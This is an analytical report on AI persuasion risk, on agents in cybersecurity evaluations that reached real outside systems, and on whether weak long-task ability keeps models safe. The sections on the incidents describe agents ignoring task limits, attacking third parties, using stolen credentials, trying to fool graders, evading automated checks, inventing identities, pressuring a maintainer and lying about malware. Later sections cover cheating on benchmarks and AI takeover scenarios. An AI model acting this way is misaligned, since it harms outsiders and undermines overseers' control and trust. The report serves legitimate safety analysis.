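The participants in these experiments were a captive audience to some extent, since they had volunteered for a study and the 2026 group paid them about £12 an hour. But they could leave after two exchanges, and people in the 2025 study stayed for seven on average, although staying longer earned them nothing extra. Both groups of researchers still doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political conversation without being paid. The measured effects are therefore better read as estimates of how much a model can persuade people who are paying attention than of how much it would sway a country.

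Getting people's attention is the hard part. Platforms can verify accounts and block bots, and how many people see a message tends to matter more than how persuasive it is. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) therefore compares chatbots with real campaign advertisements, which is closer to the choice a campaign faces than a comparison with debaters. Still, campaigns already reach voters with billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to hold the conversations that follow. The companies that run popular chatbots have the largest audience.

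Trust may be a firmer limit on AI persuasion. The human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, so the results don't show that a model could be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. Labelling messages as AI-written is a weaker defence, since earlier research has not found that it makes them less persuasive.

Rival persuaders would presumably offset some of the effect. If both parties in an election use equally good models, neither gains much, though a model's developer could still favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Small charities might even catch up with rich ones. But rival persuaders don't protect victims of fraud, who usually hear from only one side.

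A more basic objection is that argument is not manipulation. In the experiments, much of the models' persuasion consisted of giving people reasons and facts, and someone who changes their mind because of a true fact has not been harmed. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Helen King (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguishes using evidence to help people choose in their own interest from exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The accuracy results complicate this distinction, because a confident argument built on false facts can mislead people without playing on their emotions.

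Google DeepMind tested manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Compared with a control group, participants who talked to a model told to manipulate them had 3.44 times the odds of switching sides on financial questions, 2.10 times on public policy and 1.42 times on health. The model's success in one field did not predict its success in another, so ability is uneven even within persuasion. King cautions that these results do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

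### OpenAI drops persuasion, Google adds manipulation

The two companies went opposite ways in 2025. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

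The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought that only the last criterion could technically justify removing persuasion, and objected that mass persuasion might be impossible to undo once it started. The follow-up results count somewhat against him, since the effect of a single conversation mostly wore off, but an election result stays in place after the opinions behind it have faded. Severity seems to be a better reason for leaving persuasion out. The later experiments show that researchers can measure the skill and that models outperform trained people in text, but nobody has traced a convincing path from opinion shifts of a few points to thousands of deaths.

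In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google was adding a critical level for harmful manipulation, a risk OpenAI had dropped from its own framework. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the level exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, on the grounds that the harm would come slowly and that society can defend itself.

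Both companies thus rely on society's defences. Google took them as a reason for lighter security and kept testing its models, while OpenAI took the need for wider solutions as one reason to deal with persuasion elsewhere. The advantage of continued testing is that it would reveal a sudden jump in persuasive skill before release.

OpenAI kept one form of persuasion in its framework, as part of long-range autonomy, a capability it is researching. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions leading to severe harm without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". A model that can deceive people but can't run a long operation by itself does not meet this definition, even if a criminal runs the operation.

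## Strong skills with poor judgement

A model's weaknesses often limit the harm it can do, because somebody has to make up for them first. But a weakness can also cause harm when the model is skilled enough to act on it. For example, an agent that mistakes a real company's network for a training exercise will break in if it is an excellent hacker, but will fail to get in if it is a poor one.

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues described this Golem Problem as a possibility that needed research, and gave the example of a model that excels at coding but has little awareness of context. By the end of August, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed that agents in their own hacking tests had acted against outsiders.

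### Ignorance, disregard and bad instructions

An agent may overstep a boundary for any of three reasons:

1. Ignorance: the agent has a false picture of its situation, for example because it takes a real server for part of an exercise.
2. Disregard: the agent's own reasoning identifies the action as out of bounds, and the agent goes ahead anyway.
3. Bad instructions: the operators gave it wrong, incomplete or impossible orders.

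More than one reason can apply to the same case. Asking what would have stopped the agent helps tell them apart. Correct information would stop an ignorant agent, and a clear rule would stop one that was only badly instructed. Neither would stop an agent that disregards rules it understands. The golem of legend does harm by following orders too literally, so it can illustrate ignorance and bad instructions but not disregard.

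In a CSIS paper, Musheno draws a related distinction between dangerous models and misaligned ones, which don't behave as their developers and users intended. A model can be either without being the other. Musheno treats the Hugging Face intrusion as an early case of a model being both.

The main evidence for an agent's reasons is its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. Here, saying that an agent "knew" something means only that the agent wrote it in that text, which may be incomplete.

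### Three sets of tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI let outside researchers examine its case, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. The other two cases come from the testers' own accounts, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

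| Tester | How many went out of bounds | What they affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate | Hugging Face's systems, including private database records and code; parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | 6 of 141,006 runs | Three organisations, including several hundred rows of one company's data |
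| AISI, 25 to 28 July 2026 | 10 of 122 runs, with 19 separate actions | Volunteers and other users of open-source software; no known lasting harm |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents also got into other third-party environments.

### Disregard at Hugging Face

The investigators' findings in August contradict most of the early reporting. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to a test and may not have considered their work cheating.

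OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across one another, and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within hours they could work out the correct answer to any task. But they assumed that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. Most of their later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into finding out how this grader worked so they could fool it.

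As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, no such grader existed. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had. Hundreds of them showed poor judgement by attacking a company because they guessed wrongly how their work would be marked, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help.

The agents did not misunderstand the boundary. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and in their reasoning they often described Hugging Face as outside the task. One agent justified going on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. One refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

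Disregard therefore fits this case best, though the impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for a way around the rules. Some may also have treated other agents' messages as orders, because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain situations. But of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason, while 97 sought information about the grader.

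The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, so the evidence supports the claim that agents often understood this, but not that they nearly always did. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its work and expect that they missed others.

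OpenAI made mistakes of its own. According to CyberScoop, the company traced the behaviour back to May and concluded that it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to Musheno, OpenAI discovered the agents' activity when it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed work, but the agents rebuilt their channel within days.

### Anthropic's mistaken simulations

In Anthropic's tests, the prompt wrongly told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where to search. Designers of such tests often add realistic details, so a real-looking company was not clear evidence that anything had gone wrong.

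The three models involved each reacted differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four, it eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. In two of them, it went on to argue that the company must be part of the exercise. Bad instructions explain how these runs began, but in at least two of them the model disregarded its own conclusion that the system was real.

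Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Early in its reasoning, the model had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet must be simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which was the correct year. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to the Golem Problem, because the model had the right rule but was wrong about the facts.

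The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. The intrusion resulted from ignorance, and the model stopped once it noticed that the machine was unconnected to the exercise and concluded that the machine was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That description is fair for the research version but much less convincing for Opus 4.7, and the company has an interest in the milder reading. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it finds a way out, because many of the other runs may never have offered one. Outsiders would not have supplied a better count, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

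Anthropic concluded that whether a model acts properly or harmfully depends on how well it understands its situation. Criminals can exploit this by lying to the model, as the operators behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign did when they told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. If a model holds back only when it understands the circumstances correctly, anyone who can mislead it can remove the restraint.

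### False identities in AISI's tests

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 (3%). The gap between these rates is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and messages online, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressured the volunteer who had to approve it. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code.

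Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to delay a comment from its second account "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This suggests it understood well how people decide whom to trust. The plan doesn't show whether the agent believed the volunteer was a real person, because it could have made the same plan if it thought it was in a simulation. AISI says the evidence on this point is mixed, so it remains unclear whether the agent didn't know the volunteer was real or knew and went ahead anyway.

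Bad instructions partly explain why the agents overstepped. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI never told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI had not been sure that models with safety training needed such rules. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its limits. But in other runs, an agent overstepped despite having everything it needed to solve the task properly.

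A reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 didn't solve its challenge in any of the runs in which it went out of bounds. The agents at Hugging Face were also stuck, and so were two of Anthropic's three models. This is a second way weakness can be the hazard. An agent with strong skills and a large budget has every reason to try other routes when it can't finish a task by the permitted one.

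### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than Sol, behaved similarly in simulated tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that independent testers saw Astra attempt supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on. Astra also created fake identities, as Mythos 5 had done in AISI's tests. Sometimes it asked for permission, received no approval and went ahead. Asking shows that Astra recognised it needed permission, so the most natural explanation for those runs is that it disregarded the lack of approval.

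OpenAI nonetheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. It reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably, citing a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding tool Codex. Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent testers' less favourable findings. Both sets of findings could be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary programming and still overstep when its job is to hack something difficult.

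### The case that this was to be expected

Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", but he was surprised that AISI had run the agents with unrestricted internet access. The testers had told the models to hack, switched off filters that block hacking, and given them a way to reach real targets. The public doesn't get the models in that state, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its tests. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a publicity stunt. That suspicion doesn't fit AISI well, because it sells no models and was reporting its own mistakes.

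Willison is right about the opportunity. Agents told to attack something, with access to the whole internet, will sometimes attack the wrong thing. None of these cases shows how often a released model would do so in ordinary use.

The test conditions explain less about the agents' choices. AISI ran seven models on its challenge, and the five other than Mythos 5 and Sol took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, though some may have lacked the skill to try. OpenAI's agents broke a clear rule. The internal OpenAI model that got into a research organisation's databases in June had been asked five ordinary research questions, and nobody had told it to hack.

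One of the three investigators, writing about a different incident, takes nearly the opposite view to Willison's. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator wrote that the Hugging Face attack had come as a surprise and called it "a major warning shot". The evidence supports a warning about agents with strong hacking skills, long running times and weak containment, but it is much less relevant to chatbots.

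### When more general competence would lower the risk

Better general competence should reduce ignorance. A model that understood dates, domain names and the normal contents of a test would be less likely to mistake a real company for a fictional one. The most recent of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped, though the company cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. A more competent agent would also get stuck less often, at least until its developers gave it harder tasks. If its instructions were incomplete or impossible, it could notice and ask about them, but asking helps only if it waits for the answer.

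Greater competence does not stop an agent from disregarding limits it understands, and it makes each violation more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10% of its runs and succeeds in a fifth of those, so that 2% of all runs do damage. A more competent successor never oversteps through ignorance, but it still disregards limits as often and succeeds in 80% of the runs where it oversteps. If disregard caused a fifth of the original violations, the successor does damage in 1.6% of runs. If disregard caused half of them, the figure is 4%. The successor does damage less often only if disregard caused less than a quarter of the original violations.

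Nobody has measured that share, and it may change as models improve. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, strengthened the behaviour seen at Hugging Face. If it did, more of this training could make models both more capable and more inclined to disregard limits.

Agents can sometimes make up for gaps in one another's abilities, as they did at Hugging Face, which weakens Morris and colleagues' point that an uneven system depends on people to do this. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time. If so, the short time horizons of individual agents may offer less protection. Most of the agents' efforts to avoid detection were short-sighted, however. They worked around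 whichever automated check blocked the next step and rarely tried to hide from people. Agents that disregarded limits in the same way but planned better would be harder to catch.

AISI has concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay inside. It is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that every task has a permitted solution. Network controls can stop an agent whether it is mistaken, badly instructed or knowingly out of bounds, but only if it can't get past them, and OpenAI's agents could.

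## Weak long-horizon autonomy as a safety margin

An agent that gets past its controls may still be unable to do anything lasting with its freedom. To hide, earn money or copy itself elsewhere, it might have to work for weeks without help, and current models do such work badly. Developers and outside evaluators have relied on this weakness when judging that a model is safe enough to use. Their inability argument has four premises:

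1. The harm requires long work without human help.
2. Tests show that the model can't do work of that length.
3. The tests drew out the best the model can do.
4. The gap between what the model can do and what the harm requires will last until the next test.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true, so small doubts add up. If those doubts are independent, an evaluator who is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

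### How evaluators have used the argument

The argument comes from work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a general-purpose model, claiming that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch divides this claim into several red lines and offers evidence that the model has crossed none of them. The paper presents it as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

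A month later, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI worked out a version for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They identify the ways a model could enable attacks, choose proxy tasks for each, set the test conditions, and connect the results to the main claim. Developers can hardly make that argument now for the strongest models, which have completed long simulated attacks by themselves.

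The argument lasted longer for autonomy in general. In August 2025, METR concluded that GPT-5, and incremental improvements on it, were unlikely to pose risks through automating AI research or through rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR also tried to support the premise that its tests measured the model's best performance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, although the review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to uncover anything that would make the measurements misleading.

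In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement and extended its forecast by six months, provided the trend held. It estimated the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. If the highest figure was right and horizons doubled every four months, they would reach about 16 hours by the end of the forecast. Someone who thought the harms in question needed weeks of unaided work could therefore accept the forecast even if the measurement was far off.

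The evidence in 2026 has been less direct. In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer revealed its limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

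In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. But METR did not consider any of its time-horizon figures for the model robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

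### Reasons to think the weakness protects

Long projects require decisions about what to do next, and models are worse at these than at tasks with a checkable answer. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one exercise from the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. One explanation is that developers can automatically reward a model for working code but cannot quickly check whether it has chosen a good research direction.

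Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern at OpenAI, where more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. An extortion gang can provide that intervention, but an agent that has escaped from its operators would have to get it from someone else.

METR has also compared how much improvement people and AI agents can buy with the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that didn't work, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that the agents became worse value than a person at budgets of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.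 The agents were competitive only on small budgets, so they had trouble with the sustained effort that a long harmful project would need.

METR's time-horizon tests may even overstate how long an agent could keep going in the outside world. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's account of how its tasks differ from real ones. They don't involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. An agent trying to avoid its operators would face opponents, limited resources and serious consequences for mistakes. Witkin concludes more broadly that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will become that dangerous. If he is right, the benchmark can't support an inability argument either.

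Clumsy agents also tend to be easier to detect. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol described a model that cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had discovered this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also discover something worse. But METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. The protection also depends on somebody looking, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

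Morris and colleagues suggested that an uneven model's dependence on people may also protect against loss of control. But they think a rising capability floor may be a sign that a model is developing what it needs to carry out complex plans. On that view, the protection weakens as a model's ordinary abilities improve, even if it acquires no new dangerous skill. METR gave the argument some support in June, saying that limited capability mattered more than alignment in preventing a catastrophic loss of control by current models.

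### Whether the harm needs one long task

Fewer harms require long unaided work than it may seem, because many large projects consist of short tasks. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could split the problems between them. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

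Sending fraudulent messages to 10,000 people is like solving a set of maths problems, because each message can be handled separately. Taking over a single well-defended network is more like debugging, because what an intruder learns about one machine affects what to try on the next. A model's time horizon is therefore little help in predicting whether it can carry out the fraud, but much more help in predicting whether it can take over the network.

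Even a project whose parts depend on one another can be divided if somebody checks each part. Suppose a 160-hour project consists of 40 pieces of four hours each, and an agent gets each piece right 75% of the time. It would get all 40 right on the first try about once in 100,000 projects. If a person checks every piece and tells the agent to redo the bad ones, the agent needs an average of about 53 attempts in total. If the agent always fails on some pieces, the person has to do those.

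Criminals and spies already use models roughly this way, making a few decisions themselves and leaving long stretches of work to the model. Agents can also divide work among themselves, as they did in the multi-day attack on Hugging Face that Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes.

AI research is a legal example of people and models sharing the work. Anthropic has set a threshold at which its models speed up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached this threshold, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* It then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

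METR estimated that, as of October, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that means 80% of the additional speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, just short of the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks the report and Anthropic's policy show that the company has already crossed it. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of the report.

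People remained in control of this research and used the models mainly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An evaluator could therefore have correctly reported that no model could replace Anthropic's researchers, even while research there was moving almost twice as fast. If the danger is that AI progress outruns safety work, a model's need for human help offers little protection.

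### What a time horizon can't rule out

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes people. Those people are new to the task, so a two-hour horizon covers work that a new employee could do in two hours and an experienced one might do much faster.

A model can also complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone planning a harmful project could try to build it from tasks the model always completes.

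The horizon says even less about tasks much longer than those in the test. METR's curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, for which k is about 0.845. On a 160-hour task, this curve gives it a 12.5% chance of success. Ord's constant failure rate, which fitted METR's data about as well, gives 0.1% for the same task, because the model would have to survive ten half-lives. The two answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred at a length where METR has little or no data. A one-in-eight chance is not an inability if the attacker needs only one success.

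Testers can measure a model's horizon only if they have tasks it fails. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The estimates also depend on how long the tasks take people, but when METR enlarged its test in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks (METR, 2026).

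GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the answer. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

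| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know whether the model can do a job properly, but it is less suitable for safety, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show that it would have failed without cheating. An agent that wanted to escape would also benefit from being good at exploiting bugs in its surroundings. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because a model that finds the answer to a long task in a badly protected file has not shown that it can work for 270 hours.

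These runs are relevant to the second premise, about what tests show, and the third, that the tests drew out the model's best work. Any capability test can also miss skills that better tools, prompts or budgets would reveal.

### How many doublings are left

Suppose a harm requires one indivisible task that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours falls short by a factor of 10, or 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). At four months per doubling, closing the gap would take about 13 months.

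Someone who thinks a model must be more reliable to be dangerous can start from the 80% horizon. METR found in 2025 that this was between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, so 3.1 hours is a reasonable figure for the same model. Reaching 160 hours from there takes 5.7 doublings, or about 23 months at the same rate.

The rate is uncertain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's enlarged test gave a similar 196 days for the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. The table uses three of these rates, rounding 129 days to four months.

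| Starting horizon | Doublings to 160 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 5.7 | 17 months | 23 months | 37 months |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.3 | 10 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 40 hours (50% success) | 2.0 | 6 months | 8 months | 13 months |

The 40-hour row uses newer information from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November update. In that update, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. The 40-hour figure is second-hand and comes from a test with different tasks, so the step from 16 to 40 hours is not an exact measure of progress between two models.

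These extrapolations are fragile, partly because models' current horizons are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol would be 15 months away from a 160-hour horizon if METR counts cheating as failure, 5 months away if it excludes those runs, and already past it if it counts cheating as success. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also described correcting an error that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too long. At four months per doubling, a 20% reduction adds only about six weeks to the wait.

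The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also varies. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about a tenth as long rather than a quarter or a sixth. If the 16-hour model had the same ratio, its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half, and the wait from there would be 27 months instead of 23.

Software tasks may be a poor guide to other work. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026) says that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks, partly because models see poorly. At four months per doubling, these tasks would lag software by 21 to 27 months. An agent running a business through ordinary websites would face this obstacle unless it could do the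 same things by writing code.

Data on real work inside AI companies suggest a similar delay. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart and finds that, at 80% success, the horizons on real work are more than 30 times shorter. That gap equals about five doublings, or 20 months. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

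Part of this difference may come from how people use the systems. In a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra described a similar problem with counting the software issues that AI resolves. Once AI can resolve one type of issue, people use it for all issues of that type, so the issues that remain are the ones it can't resolve. Progress would also look slower than it is if employees gave agents harder work as the agents improved.

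The calculations also assume a steady rate, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is speeding up AI research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the 13-month wait would shrink to less than seven months. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth had also shown no sign of slowing, but neither reason guarantees that the trend will continue.

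The target of 160 hours is the number least supported by evidence. No experiment has established how much unaided work any particular catastrophe requires, or that the work has to be a single task. A fourfold error in the target moves the date by eight months, as much as the same error in the starting horizon.

### Narayanan and Christiano on escape

Narayanan, one of the two proponents of the "normal technology" view, rejects inability as a basis for safety. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss whether a model could escape and copy itself. Narayanan would assume that every model can. "Safety shouldn't rely on that being difficult," he said. He calls this partly a conservative assumption, so he is not claiming that the models of the time could do it.

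His main reason is that a protection that works completely until it fails leaves society unprepared. If weak models spread and cause small problems, people can build defences that improve as models do. If the first model to escape is a very strong one, nobody will have had practice in containing escaped models. So a long period in which models cannot escape may delay preparations for the time when they can.

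Cotra doubted that defences would keep up, because AI systems with the wrong goals might coordinate against human control. Defenders could then no longer rely on some systems to keep others in check. She also pointed out that Narayanan's plan assumes a clear warning will come before it is too late. He agreed, and said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right measurement.

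Cotra and Narayanan came close to agreeing on what would change Narayanan's mind. Cotra imagined having full access to information from inside AI companies and seeing them rapidly hand over broad decisions to their AI systems. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. METR had a limited version of that access when it investigated Anthropic, and it found that research had sped up but people were still in charge. This fits Narayanan's expectation that people will direct AI for some time, but the pace is closer to what Cotra feared.

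Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, organised by the AI Safety Foundation, he argued that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people are powerless to stop them. He sees a meaningful risk even within six to twelve months. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%.

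Christiano acknowledges that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports such numbers, and that any figure is a subjective opinion. He expects much faster progress within a year or two because AI is beginning to automate AI research. He also thinks that current training rewards models for getting high scores by cheating, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. His forecast doesn't depend on extrapolating time horizons.

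In his view, the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same path as a takeover attempt would. He names two main things that were missing: the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome, and they lacked the ambition to take full control. Both are matters of motive, so if he is right, the agents' weakness at long tasks was not the main reason the attack stopped short of something worse.

In June, before the attack, METR had instead treated limited capability as the more important constraint. Seizing an evaluation's computers over several days is also much easier than taking over a country, because it requires no income, political support or ability to survive a determined response by governments. The attack is good evidence that many agents can cooperate for days on a hacking task, but little evidence about whether they could keep a takeover going for months.

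Narayanan and Christiano disagree about how likely a takeover is and how fast AI will progress, but neither would rely on a model's current weakness instead of other precautions. Narayanan would build up society's defences, while Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and institutions that would let them stop later.

### When the margin holds

Weak autonomy protects best against harms that require a single chain of work that can't be divided, when no person or group of agents is available to do the difficult parts. Some kinds of loss of control fit this description, such as a lone model trying to survive for months on computers it doesn't own. Most misuse doesn't, because the attacker can help with the difficult parts.

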